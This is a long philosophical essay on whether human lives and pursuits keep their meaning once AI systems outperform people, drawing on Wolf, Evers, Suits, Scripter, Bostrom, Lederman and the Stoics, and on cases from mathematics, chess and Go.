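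One objection to Evers is that if value depends on the speaker's standards, "Sisyphus's life is meaningful" is true when Sisyphus says it, although most of us think it false. Evers first replies that people who disagree are often comparing their tastes or values. If a man says that the fish sticks are delicious, his wife can reply "No, they're disgusting" even if he has described his own taste correctly. Evers's second and better reply is that a subjectivist about value doesn't have to treat value judgements as reports about the speaker. If these judgements express attitudes instead, we express our own attitude when we call Sisyphus's life meaningless, and we can reject what he says without appealing to an objective fact.

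Wolf objects that people can be wrong about their own lives. Someone may suddenly realize that an activity they have pursued with enthusiasm is shallow. Evers says they are judging their former standards by their present ones. That seems incomplete, because people who have such realizations usually think they have learned something, not merely changed. But people sometimes decide during a depression that their old enthusiasms were empty, and later think that this was the mistake. Evers can say that they are again judging by their present standards. Wolf wants there to be a fact about which judgement was right, but according to Evers she concedes that a plausible account of objective value is "an unsolved problem in philosophy".

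Evers gives four reasons to doubt that meaning requires objective value:

- Most of us are confident that Darwin's and Einstein's lives were meaningful. We would probably remain so if we learned that there were no objective values.
- Imagine that the only person in a world discovers important truths about the universe and is delighted by them. It isn't clear that her life would be more meaningful if knowledge had objective value.
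- Many people who hope that God gives their lives meaning want to matter to someone. An abstract fact about value, which is nobody's point of view, would not satisfy them.
- Artists' lives can be meaningful because of the beauty they create, and beauty is probably subjective. If one subjective value can give a life meaning, it is unclear why others could not.

Evers supports the fourth reason by noting that people can't sincerely call something beautiful unless they have had some positive experience of it. This would be strange if beauty had nothing to do with their responses. An objectivist could answer that beauty is subjective but that producing experiences of it is objectively valuable. Evers objects that a life spent promoting the bandleader James Last might then be more meaningful than one spent promoting Bach, since it might produce more of these experiences. The objectivist could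 reply that the depth of the experiences matters as well as their number, so this objection is not decisive. Evers doesn't claim to have refuted Wolf, and the first reason seems the strongest.

People who deny objective value can still deny that counting tiles makes a life meaningful, and they can still be wrong about their own lives. For example, a researcher who wants above all to cure a disease has not achieved what she thinks she has if her assistant secretly faked the data. People who deny objective value can also disagree with someone who knows all the facts, reasons well and still ranks tiles above children, and they can try to change that person's mind. But they cannot say that the person has missed an independent fact about what is valuable.

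This is less comforting than it sounds, because denying objective value doesn't guarantee that a life is fully meaningful by the standards of the person living it. The mathematician still has the same standards after the model solves the problem. Those standards may rank discovering a theorem above teaching one, so the mathematician might honestly conclude that the new life is meaningful but less so than the old one would have been.

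### What people say about fulfilled dictionary-copiers

Philosophers tend to assume that everyone shares their reaction to Sisyphus Fulfilled. Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson (2021), in *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life*, ran six experiments with 2,539 participants in total to test whether ordinary people judge the meaningfulness of someone else's life by that person's feelings of interest, engagement and fulfilment, or by objective conditions such as the person's effects on others.

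In the first pair of experiments, both independently made a difference. The second pair concerned lives spent on senseless activities, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. Participants thought positive feelings made even these lives more meaningful. The third pair concerned people engaged in morally bad activities. Participants did not consider their lives meaningful, even if those people felt fulfilled.

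These results don't fit either philosophical theory. Participants seem to have counted benefits to others separately from fulfilment, but if attitude were all that mattered, those benefits would make no independent difference. Wolf, for her part, doubts that unnoticed benefits would help Sisyphus. Participants also seem to have given the happy dictionary-copier some credit, whereas on Wolf's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a life gains no meaning from a project that is not truly worthwhile, however satisfying it is.

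A defender of Wolf could say that popular opinion might be wrong. But Wolf supports her view partly by showing that it combines two popular ideas, "find your passion" and "be part of something larger than yourself", so she has some reason to care what people think. A better reply is that "meaningful" is ambiguous. Some participants may have meant only that copying a dictionary was meaningful to the copier, which Wolf could accept. Others may have assumed that anyone who enjoys it must be getting something out of it, such as a larger vocabulary.

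*What makes a life meaningful?* (2022) reports two further studies. The first, which drew on Wolf's work, found that people attribute more meaning to the lives of those who are successful, competent and engaged in valuable and important goals. The second, which took up the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's objection to Wolf, found that the way the parts of a life fit together matters too. The result about success is unwelcome for anyone whom a machine has beaten, because an observer might well think that eleven years of work would have been more meaningful if they had ended in a proof.

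Neither set of experiments can show whether value is objective. If participants agree that helping others makes a life more meaningful, that is evidence of a shared standard, which Evers allows for.

### Implanted desires

Another problem with Sisyphus Fulfilled is that his passion comes from a drug the gods gave him. Wolf can think of only two ways the drug could work. It might delude him into seeing something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or it might dull his mind so that he no longer notices how futile the work is. Either way, he is worse off in at least one respect. She finds the delusion more plausible, because she thinks people can be fulfilled only by something they see as good or worthwhile. Eating a perfectly ripe peach can give intense pleasure, but nobody would call it fulfilling.

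There seems to be a third possibility, in which Sisyphus has a strange desire but no false belief. He might know that nothing will come of the work and want to do it anyway, much as people climb a hill knowing that they will have to walk back down.

The drug is also probably not the main problem. Suppose the gods secretly inject a bored nurse with a love of nursing. We might object that they should have asked her, but her patients need her, and her work would probably be more meaningful than before. Ordinary passions also have causes that nobody chose. Hormones contribute to parents' love for a newborn, and a child may love football because everyone else in the house does. If we object more strongly to Sisyphus's desire than to the nurse's, this is probably because his work is pointless.

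One reply is that meaning requires a history. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, distinguishes "thin" subjectivism, which considers only a person's attitudes, from "thick" subjectivism, on which meaning comes from commitments, projects and identities that develop over a lifetime. An attitude that the gods had just given Sisyphus would not be a commitment of that kind. But Scripter allows that people can change suddenly, as in a religious conversion. Sisyphus would also build up a history with his stone, and after a thousand years it would be longer than any human career.

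A more useful test is whether people would still want to have a desire once they knew where it came from. A man who spends every evening on a phone game may lose his taste for it when he learns how carefully the company timed the rewards to keep him playing. The nurse might be angry with the gods and still be glad that she loves her work. The test isn't perfect, since a strong enough drug could make Sisyphus approve of the drug, but people can apply it to themselves.

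### Pretending

Craig thinks that people who make up a meaning for their lives are deceiving themselves. If God does not exist, Craig argues, life is objectively meaningless, and nobody who knows this can live both consistently and happily. To be happy, a person therefore "pretends life has meaning". In bethinking's *The Absurdity of Life Without God*, Craig adds Blaise Pascal's observation that people fill their time with trivial distractions to keep despair away. If Craig is right, people can take comfort in self-made meaning only by forgetting that they made it.

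The scholar Loyal Rue recommended something like this. He accepted nihilism as a "monstrous truth" and proposed to oppose it with a "Noble Lie". In *Testing the Truth of the Noble Lie*, a review of Rue's 1994 book, Gilbert writes that Rue defended the lie by arguing that deception is an unavoidable part of life and culture, and therefore morally acceptable. According to Craig, Rue thought we needed the lie because, if all people choose their own values, either their pursuit of fulfilment undermines social order or the state sacrifices their fulfilment to impose order. Rue thought that only an inspiring lie could lead people to cooperate voluntarily.

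But people can usually take something seriously while knowing that they made it. Parents may choose their daughter's name from a book, knowing they could have chosen another, and it is still her name. Someone who makes a promise knows that she created the obligation and can still feel bound by it. The mathematician can likewise say that the class matters because the children enjoy it and learn from it. That would be a pretence only if the mathematician also claimed that the universe had arranged the class.

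Craig's conclusion depends on the word "objectively". A life without objective meaning is meaningless only if all meaning must be objective, which his opponents deny. Craig also wants a life to have ultimate significance. But Maitzen argues in *On God and Our Ultimate Purpose* that not even God could supply an ultimate purpose. If he is right, believers who think they have such significance are mistaken.

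Wolf's point about fulfilment suggests a better version of the charge. People who care about something usually see it as worth caring about, and this may be hard to sustain if they believe it matters only because they care. But a mother who sits up with a feverish child is thinking about the fever. Her love explains why the child's discomfort moves her, and she can fetch a glass of water without hiding this from herself. The tile-counter may find this harder, because there is nothing else about the tiles to think about.

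People who have been overtaken by machines at their work may be more tempted to deceive themselves about facts than about value. A mathematician, for example, could start on another open problem and avoid finding out whether a model has already solved it. That would be self-deception whether or not value is objective.

### Cosmic scale

Human beings live for a few decades each on one small planet, which can make it seem that nothing they care about matters much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Benatar grants that lives can have meaning from a personal, social or human perspective, but argues that they are bad because they lack cosmic meaning, the greatest kind.

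In "Our Cosmic Insignificance" (2014), Guy Kahane takes the worry seriously but argues that our significance depends on how our value compares with the value of everything else, not on our size. Empty space and lifeless rock have no value, so a universe with more of them does not make us less significant. We may have immense cosmic significance if we are the only intelligent life, but perhaps not if the universe is full of wiser and happier creatures. Kahane thinks we can't yet tell. The same reasoning implies that God would overshadow us, so people who want to be cosmically significant may have a reason to hope that we are alone.

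If Kahane is right, the size of the universe is no reason to doubt the value of what people do. A painkiller relieves a headache as well in a large universe as in a small one. Other valuable things in the universe could reduce the patient's share of the total value, but the headache would be just as worth treating.

By Kahane's standard, machines could threaten a person's significance more than galaxies do. A model that proves hundreds of theorems makes any one mathematician's contribution a smaller part of what humanity knows, which the existence of more stars doesn't do. That might matter to someone who wanted a large share of the credit, but it matters very little for most pursuits. Parents, for example, don't find their children less important because there are two billion others.

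Wolf instead uses insignificance as an argument against living only for oneself. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), she thinks people who recognize how small a place they occupy should also recognize that their point of view is only one among many. A life devoted entirely to one's own fulfilment or survival then looks silly, because it seems to express the belief that nobody else's happiness matters.

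This is a good objection to selfishness, but self-made meaning doesn't have to be selfish. A woman may spend her weekends restoring a river because she cares about the river and the people who swim in it. The meaning comes from her caring, but she cares about something other than herself. Evers similarly points out that people can find a completely egocentric life meaningless without believing in objective values.

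### Meanings with a history

A pursuit could pass all of these tests and still not help someone who has just lost a different one. Optimists often respond to the worry that AI will take away meaningful work by pointing to other sources of meaning, such as families, sport, clubs and volunteering. Danaher adds that some of these are better than paid work, which often involves rigid hierarchies and little autonomy. Scripter accepts that people who grew up in a world without jobs might live meaningful lives, but people who are losing their jobs now have built their lives around work.

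On a thick subjectivist view, a good source of meaning isn't necessarily a source for everyone. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem". Suppose self-driving lorries replace long-haul drivers almost overnight, including some who saw life on the road as part of who they were. A local choir might be an excellent source of meaning for its members, but such a driver may not be able to sing, and may have come to love driving partly because it gave them so much time alone. The habits that helped someone find meaning in one activity can make it harder to find in another.

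Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role, a "meaning wipe". A driver whose employer goes bankrupt suffers a whack but can look for another firm. If nobody employs drivers any more, the driver also suffers a wipe. Rapid change makes both worse. Scripter quotes the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who contrasts adjusting to the washing machine, the dishwasher and the air-conditioner over a lifetime with living through a century of progress in five years.

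This account explains a loss that some other theories do not. Suppose one of the drivers finds a job that does more good than haulage ever did. The driver may still reasonably grieve for the old job, but if a life gets its meaning only from its good consequences, the driver has lost nothing. The philosopher Michael Cholbi sees grief as a response to losing someone in whom we have invested part of our identity. Scripter draws on this view to suggest that people can grieve for a career in a similar way.

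Scripter's objection is to the idea that people can produce a new commitment on demand, not to self-made meaning as such, because Scripter locates meaning in people's own commitments. The philosopher Samuel Mortimer argues that a worker's commitments make work meaningful, and describes commitment as "an act of the will". Scripter agrees that meaning comes from commitments but, following Frankfurt, doubts that a displaced worker can form new ones at will. The objection therefore applies more to Sartre's method than to Frankfurt's.

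Scripter sometimes overstates the conclusion, as when the paper's summary describes a loss that "cannot be compensated for or offset elsewhere". A ballet dancer whose knees fail at thirty-five might become a devoted teacher. She may always miss dancing, but her life could have as much meaning as it did before. Scripter concedes that people can form new identities and that some do so easily. Still, Scripter does show that the change may take years and that some people may never complete it. This is a serious problem, especially for someone in their fifties, and the consoling reply usually omits it.

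The mathematician is the kind of person Scripter has in mind. The model's proof was a meaning whack, and it will be part of a meaning wipe if models keep solving such problems first. After concentrating on one question for eleven years, the mathematician may also have little interest in anything else. Advising the mathematician to take up gardening would probably not help, at least for a while.

But after eleven years on the problem, the mathematician knows which approaches fail and why, and so may see what is surprising in the model's proof when most readers can only check it. Explaining the proof to students would draw on the same knowledge and much of the same identity. The most accessible new meanings are probably close to the old one. The mathematician still has the post, colleagues and library that make these meanings possible, though they would not restore the hope of settling the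 question.

Scripter's argument about identity hardly applies to the warehouse worker, who never built a life around picking orders. Danaher may well be right that this worker has better sources of meaning outside the job, provided there is enough money to pursue them. Scripter adds that in a society organized around employment, people who lose a job can also lose their place in society, and this may be true even if they disliked the job. But the worker doesn't need a new commitment to replace the picking. A worker who spent those years coaching a children's football team at weekends still has that commitment after robots take over the job.

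## Pursuits that keep their point when machines do them better

A machine may one day coach children's football better than the warehouse worker does. If the point of the coaching is to make the children play well, the worker should probably step aside, but a better coach makes little difference if the point is to spend Saturday mornings together.

So whether a pursuit keeps its point depends on where its value comes from. Four sources are especially important:

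| Source of value | Example | When a machine does it better |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Clean drinking water | The value remains, whoever produces it |
| Being first | Discovering a comet | The person loses it if the machine gets there first |
| Being needed | Interpreting for a relative | The person loses it if the relative relies on the machine instead |
| Doing it oneself | Swimming across a lake | The value remains, because nobody else can do one's swimming |

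Most pursuits are valuable in more than one of these ways. A man who bakes bread for his family feeds them well and enjoys kneading the dough. If a machine starts making better loaves, the family still has bread and he can still knead, but they no longer need him to bake. Two people who disagree about whether his baking "still has a point" may just be thinking of different parts of its value.

### Unnecessary obstacles

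Games are the clearest case of something people value doing for themselves. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue about the insect in Aesop's fable that played all summer and had no food for the winter, the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka sets out the parts of the full definition in *Games and the Good*, a paper in two halves written with John Tasioulas:

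- The *prelusory goal* is a result that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball's being in a hole.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
- The *lusory attitude* is the player's willingness to accept these rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a harvester is not playing a game.

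If the same farmer inherited a harvester but kept using a scythe because he liked it, his harvesting would count as a game. Machines can therefore turn work into a game just by making it unnecessary.

Hurka thinks good games are valuable in two ways. They are difficult, which makes success an achievement, and people who play for the difficulty love something good for the quality that makes it good. He illustrates the value of difficulty with admittedly artificial arithmetic. Suppose a climber reaches a summit by way of two camps, and reaches each camp by completing two smaller tasks. Each of these seven goals is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal that served as a means to it. The four tasks are then worth one unit each, the camps three each and the summit seven, for a total of seventeen, compared with seven for seven unrelated successes. These values would be the same even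 if a helicopter could reach the summit in ten minutes.

But Hurka also thinks that winning a chess tournament is a lesser achievement than equally difficult political work that frees a nation from oppression, because freedom is good in itself and checkmate isn't. If people could cure every disease by pressing a button, they could still go through a doctor's procedures as a game, for the challenge. The game could require the same skill as medicine, but it wouldn't save anyone who would otherwise have died.

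### A world with nothing left but games

Suits ends *The Grasshopper* with a world in which machines supply whatever people want as soon as they think of it. People eventually tire of travelling and lying on beaches, and some go back to building houses or doing science because these are difficult. A carpenter there could have a house by wishing for one, so building it by hand is a game. Suits concludes that playing games is the highest good, since it is what people would do if they had everything else.

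Hurka rejects this conclusion, and the argument for it seems weak, because an activity can be the last one left without being the best. If a flood ruined every instrument in an orchestra except the triangle, the players might all play the triangle, but this would not make it the finest instrument. Besides playing games, people in Suits's world could presumably fall in love and listen to music.

Suits doubted that people could bear to live there. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes a passage in which the inhabitants decide that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, and then ban the computers. Eventually everyone forgets that carpentry was a game, and it becomes necessary work again. Mitchell reads this mainly as a comment on how easily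 the line between work and play already shifts.

The plan would work only if people really did forget. Tasioulas (2024) argues in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* that if we preserved jobs by restricting AI, the people who held them might feel their work was pointless, as people in unnecessary government jobs did in the Soviet Union. The carpenters who voted for the ban would have the same problem, though their grandchildren might escape it. But people can also value handmade houses without deceiving themselves. A couple may treasure a house because their friends built it, even though they know a computer would have made the walls straighter.

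Critics have also asked whether any game could stay interesting for ever. Adults soon give up noughts and crosses because they know how to force a draw. But a game that a machine has solved may still be far too hard for a person to solve, and people could always invent another. The feeling that nothing is at stake is probably a harder problem than boredom.

### Artificial purposes

Bostrom treats games as only one part of a good life in a world where nobody needs human effort. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he compares the practical demands on us to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives shape to its soft insides. Without those demands, we might turn into contented "pleasure blobs". He thinks pleasure and rich experiences, such as contemplating beauty, would already make such a life quite attractive. People could then add "artificial purpose" by adopting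 goals that restrict how they can be achieved. For example, a machine could plant a garden full of roses for a woman, but it couldn't achieve her goal for her if she wanted to grow them from cuttings with her own hands.

This makes her effort necessary but doesn't make the goal important, and she can drop it when the weather turns cold. Other people can give her a firmer purpose. Cuthbertson reports in *AI and the meaning of life* that another of Bostrom's defences against futility is "sociocultural entanglement", which includes caring for someone you love or making them a gift by hand. If the woman's father would love roses she had grown herself, a florist's roses won't do, and he will be a little worse off if she gives up, so she is needed in a way that she couldn't be just by setting herself a challenge.

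Danaher is more enthusiastic about games. His earlier article *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* proposed to contain the threat to meaning by integrating people with technology. He now considers this too uncertain, and worries that its success might draw people back into work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) instead recommends withdrawing into a life of games, family and friends. He adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game serves no higher purpose and the players know it. A pointless office job is therefore not a game, because the person doing it does it to pay the rent.

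Danaher gives three arguments for such a life:

- People flourish when they master a craft for its own sake, as a chess master or a furniture maker does. Economic pressure often forces them to compromise, and games would free them from it.
- Hannah Arendt ranked the labour that keeps us alive below the making of lasting things, and ranked both below free action among other people. Machines could do the labour and leave people the rest. Danaher puts little weight on this argument, since many readers will not accept the ranking.
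- Idleness is not necessarily a vice. People who don't have to please employers or customers can live more on their own terms.

The argument from craft is the most persuasive, but many crafts get their standards from people who rely on the product. A boatbuilder is careful with a joint because someone will go to sea in the boat. If nobody ever would, the builder could still be careful, but would have less reason to be. The argument from idleness may reassure people who don't want a purpose, but it offers little to people who want one.

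Danaher rejects the objection that a life of games would be impoverished, arguing that the friendships and skills people develop in games are real. He adds that even if such a life were worse, we might have a duty to leave some activities to machines. If self-driving cars are much safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same may be true of other activities that machines do better. This second argument gives a reason to accept the loss but doesn't reduce it.

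### Activities that nobody can finish

Following Aristotle, the philosopher Kieran Setiya distinguishes "telic" activities, which have an end point, from "atelic" ones, which don't. Driving to Toronto is telic because it ends on arrival, while contemplating a question is atelic because it has no such end. Setiya uses the distinction to explain why successful people can feel empty in middle age. They have organized their lives around projects such as writing a book or winning a promotion, and each success ends something that gave them direction. He advises them to care more about atelic activities, such as thinking about philosophy or spending time with their children.

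A machine can finish a telic project for someone, as when a robot paints their fence overnight, but it cannot finish listening to music or going for walks, because these activities have no endpoint. The mathematician's attempt to settle the open problem was telic, so success would also have ended it, and the mathematician can still think about mathematics. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because much mathematical thinking consists of trying to prove things, which is where the striving gap arises.

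According to a related theory, the most meaningful work is an open-ended practice, in which people keep revising their goals and standards as they learn. A good nurse never stops learning what good nursing involves, and getting one patient home matters as part of that larger practice. Solving sudokus has no end point either, but it becomes mere repetition once a person has mastered every technique.

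Some people who hold this theory add that machines can't take over a practice, because automation requires someone to define the steps in advance. That is no longer plausible, since nobody could have written out the steps by which AI models solved open problems in physics. A better argument is that nobody can complete an open-ended practice, so however much one participant does, there is more for the others to do. People go on doing philosophy even though they know Kant was better at it. But people can still be shut out of a practice that depends on others. A nurse needs patients, and if they all preferred machines, she could not carry on nursing.

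Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, goes further than Setiya and argues that meaning exists only here and now. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster.) Some people fear that if AI satisfied all our desires, we would have nothing to hope for. Chapman thinks having nothing to hope for might be an improvement, because hope distracts people from the meanings already in front of them. He also argues that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many others just enjoy the company, which they could have without the tedium in something like an improved village life.

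This fits the warehouse worker quite well, since the worker misses the colleagues, not the picking. It fits the mathematician less well. A good morning's work on the problem was enjoyable partly because it seemed to bring the answer closer, so its meaning was not confined to that morning. Chapman also says new meanings always spring up to replace lost ones. That may be true of a culture, but as Scripter argues, it is not always true of a person.

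### Lederman's answer to the pessimists

Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* is the fullest attempt to judge the overall loss. He has suffered fits of dread since the release of ChatGPT and wants to know whether they are justified. He sets aside practical dangers, such as poverty or human extinction, and asks whether life would be worse if everything went well and machines did all the necessary work.

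Lederman begins with discovery. Only one explorer can be the first to reach the South Pole, and if machines make all the remaining intellectual discoveries, nobody will be able to devote a life to discovering things. This might be an irreparable loss if discovery is valuable in its own right, as Lederman used to think. He now argues that if we learned an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because Fleming still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as joy, understanding or the end of a disease.

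The example shows that being first is not very important in itself, but it is less reassuring about machines. The alien kept penicillin to itself, so patients still depended on Fleming's discovery. A machine that publishes its results is more like an alien that handed out penicillin in every hospital a year before Fleming noticed the mould. Fleming would then have saved nobody, and his discovery would have mattered much less.

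Lederman discusses that loss separately, under the heading of service. He thinks that meeting other people's important needs is good in itself and accepts that its disappearance would be a real loss, but he denies that it would make life worse overall. He thinks pessimists forget how bad most jobs are. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, appealed to overworked young Chinese people by praising a life of "lying flat". Lederman also thinks there is something narcissistic about regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

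He then lists what would remain. People could love their families and friends, travel to Mars and enjoy better art than any human has made. They could take up "artificial projects", his name for Suits's games, because "game" seems the wrong word for skiing to the South Pole. They could shape their own characters, from their sense of humour to their brand of patience, which he describes as the one job no machine can take away. They could also come to understand important truths, which may be good for a person even if someone else understood them first.

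The claim about character is true in the sense that nobody else can be patient for you. But a machine could still advise you on every choice, and if you always took the advice, you might not have done much to shape your own character. It is also hard to make character your only project, because people mostly become patient or brave by dealing with something else. Love and understanding seem better candidates for the centre of a life.

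Lederman still expects to grieve. He compares the end of necessary work to the slow death of the dialects in Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's family live. The dialects have words for every stage in the life of a chestnut, and people once named every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. It is reasonable to mourn the dialects, but the young don't wish that more people had to stay, and the old don't want to go back to when meals were uncertain. He thinks professional Americans have made work so central to who they are that losing it would be the death of their culture, though their children would know how to live without it.

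His deepest fear is losing the sense that he belongs to a joint human effort. He feels part of that effort now because he understands enough of science and art, although he does not claim to be one of its stars. If machines did work that no human could follow, he would no longer feel part of anything so large, and games would not replace that feeling.

Jason Polak, a reader, objected in a comment that the essay took a sheltered, academic view. Polak thinks most people can't find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman answered that academics are if anything unusually dependent on work for meaning, because they love their jobs, and that most people are at least as good at finding meaning elsewhere. He isn't a particularly good rock climber and will never write a novel, yet climbing and reading novels are part of who he is.

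This answers the charge of snobbery but only part of the objection. People who climb at weekends usually have someone who needs them during the week, so their enjoyment doesn't show that climbing would be enough if no one needed them. Suits's utopians found that games were not enough. Lederman's better answer is that games would not have to be enough because people would still have one another, but this depends on whether machines leave them anything to do for one another.

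### Is it selfish to raise your own child?

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI could be a perfect substitute for a parent. In *Deep Utopia*, as quoted by Cuthbertson, Bostrom writes that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". As Lederman puts the argument, if you will sometimes snap at your daughter and the robot never would, it is selfish to get in the robot's way.

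Danaher's example of driving seems to support Bostrom, because a parent's wish to feel needed could hardly justify putting a child in danger. If a machine could reliably detect meningitis and a mother could not, she ought to let it check. But the stakes in most care are lower. A father who reads a bedtime story badly does no serious harm, and Lederman suggests that where needs are small, the value of helping one another may outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

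The argument also leaves out that children often want a particular person, not just the service. A girl who has saved up a joke for her father won't be satisfied if a better audience laughs at it. The value lies partly in who does it, so a machine can't do it better, for much the same reason that a stranger can't. Children still need their parents even though parents already leave a great deal to teachers and doctors who are better at it.

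This defence has a limit, because children come to love whoever looks after them. A child raised from birth by a patient machine might save the joke for the machine. In the Clearer Thinking interview, the host mentions a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who would choose the AI over some of her other friends. Personal relationships are therefore safer than services, but only as long as people still want one another.

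If Bostrom is right about the harm, parents might have to give up some tasks they love. They would not have to give up their children, and a parent freed from laundry could have more time to joke with them. It would be a problem if children got noticeably worse care in every hour they spent with a parent. That is hard to believe of an affectionate parent, since having an affectionate parent is part of what is good for a child.

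### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but according to Lederman, chess has never been more popular. He adds that he knows of nobody who gave up the high jump because of aeroplanes, and that the Greeks ran races even though they had domesticated the horse.

Chess shows that people can keep caring about an activity for decades after machines surpass them at it, though the machines may still have done harm. Polak complains that computers have made the world championship duller because so much now depends on technical preparation, and says this is why people are taking up Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. This is a sensible remedy, and it was possible because players can change a game's rules when the game stops being fun.

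They can also forbid players to consult a computer. The ban harms nobody, even if a grandmaster misses the best move because of it. A hospital that forbade its doctors to consult a better diagnostician would harm its patients. This is the main reason chess is a poor guide to the future of medicine, or of any other work that people value for its results. Polak similarly thinks that audiences for art want the finished product and not the process. Lederman replies that we might come to value the process more. Perhaps we will, but a novelist can't make readers value it.

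Lee Sedol's retirement is the best-known response to defeat by a machine in Go. He said that losing meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing". Lederman sympathizes, but suspects that he and Sedol are "out of date models" whose values a later culture will rightly revise. Sedol's case shows that a game can lose its point for a player even when the game hasn't changed, but we can't tell from one retirement how common this is.

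Other professionals kept playing, and they got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also tried new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good, so the machines did not end human creativity in Go. But the study measured the quality of moves, and players can make excellent moves while enjoying the game less than before. It also doesn't show how the programs affected people who stopped playing.

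### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder case than chess because people want its results. A rule against using AI to prove theorems would delay those results.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

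If they are right, much of mathematics can keep its point. A proof that nobody has read gives nobody any understanding, and one person can't understand it for another. According to Lederman, the work of Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, similarly suggests that mathematics might become less about getting answers and more about human understanding.

However, "understanding" could mean humanity's understanding or each mathematician's own. A model that explained its proofs better than any professor might do more for humanity's understanding than most mathematicians could, which would leave those mathematicians only their own understanding to pursue. The statement is good evidence of what leading mathematicians think their subject is for, but weaker evidence that understanding alone would keep a young mathematician working for years, since its signatories built their careers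 while there were still famous problems for people to solve.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has decided to take no graduate students. A supervisor could make that choice and still think mathematics worth doing. A doctorate normally requires an original result, and it is hard to promise a student a problem that no model will solve in the next four years, or a job afterwards. The decision is therefore better evidence about mathematics as a career than about mathematics as a pursuit. But if few people train as mathematicians, few will be able to understand the proofs, and the goal that the medallists want to protect will be harder to achieve. Chess doesn't have this problem, because children can learn it at home and play it well without a doctorate.

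The mathematician who lost the open problem could find out how much of its value lay in solving it personally by leaving the model's proof unread and carrying on. The research would then be a game in Suits's sense, with a rule against looking at the answer, and it would be as difficult as before. Some mathematicians might enjoy this for a year, but very few would spend another eleven years on it, which suggests that the difficulty was never the main thing they wanted.

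## Can a sense of worth come from within?

A novelist whose book nobody buys may decide that she wasted the ten years she spent on it. She would still expect a surgeon to take as much care with her as with a best-selling author, because she can think her work was worth little without thinking the same of herself. So the advice to find worth within oneself could mean being proud of what one does without needing success or applause, or being sure of one's worth as a person whatever one does.

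### What obsolescence threatens

*Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (Cordasco and Véliz, 2025) takes its distinction between self-esteem and self-respect from the philosopher David Sachs. Self-esteem involves pride in one's attainments, while self-respect involves insisting on one's rights, and a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. A celebrated pianist who lets her manager bully her has high self-esteem but little self-respect. A man who has failed at every job he tried may have little self-esteem, yet have enough self-respect to refuse to let his landlord walk in without knocking.

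The philosopher Stephen Darwall draws a similar line between two kinds of respect. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to some fact about a person, such as their being a person. Appraisal respect means thinking highly of someone's character or conduct. A juror may have no appraisal respect for a defendant but still owes him recognition respect, and so a fair hearing. People can have both kinds of respect for themselves. But appraising one's own character is narrower than self-esteem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) points out, someone can be pleased with herself for telling jokes well without thinking that this makes her a good person.

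Suppose software starts to translate contracts better than a woman who has done it for thirty years. Her skill is no longer rare, and clients who could use the software gain little from her help. She therefore has less to be proud of and some reason to doubt that the work is worth doing. But her right to a fair trial never depended on how well she translated, and if she was always honest about her mistakes, the software hasn't changed that part of her character.

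She could still lose self-respect indirectly. If she has always believed that only useful people deserve consideration, she may conclude that she no longer deserves it. The belief was mistaken before the software arrived, but it did her less harm then.

### The Stoic answer

The Stoics held that good character is enough for a good life. Epictetus, a Stoic born into slavery in the first century, divides everything into what is up to us and what is not. According to the *Handbook*, which his student Arrian compiled, our judgements and desires are up to us, but our bodies, property, reputations and positions are not. He advises people not to take pride in any excellence that isn't their own, such as the beauty of their horse.

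A mathematician controls neither their own reputation nor the speed of an AI model. Cicero reports a Stoic comparison with an archer, whose task is to do everything possible to shoot straight, though the wind may carry the arrow off course. The mathematician could likewise regard the eleven years as a well-aimed shot. This is a good way to think about the past but less helpful for the future, because an archer has little reason to aim at a target that someone else has already knocked down.

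Epictetus also imagines a man who worries that he will be of no use to his country if he gives up chasing wealth and office. Epictetus replies that the country won't get colonnades or public baths from him, but it doesn't get shoes from the blacksmith either. If the man gives it one more trustworthy citizen, he will have been useful. Epictetus doesn't tell him to stop caring about being useful.

The Stoic division is too sharp, since depression or a brain injury can change people's judgements against their will. Stoicism is also hard to combine with the view that humanity has no given purpose, because the Stoics thought that a rational and providential nature had made human beings to reason well and to play the parts it assigned them. Epictetus compares a person to an actor in a play whose author decides whether the part is long or short. An atheist can borrow the advice to concentrate on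 what is up to us, but needs another reason to think that character matters more than anything else.

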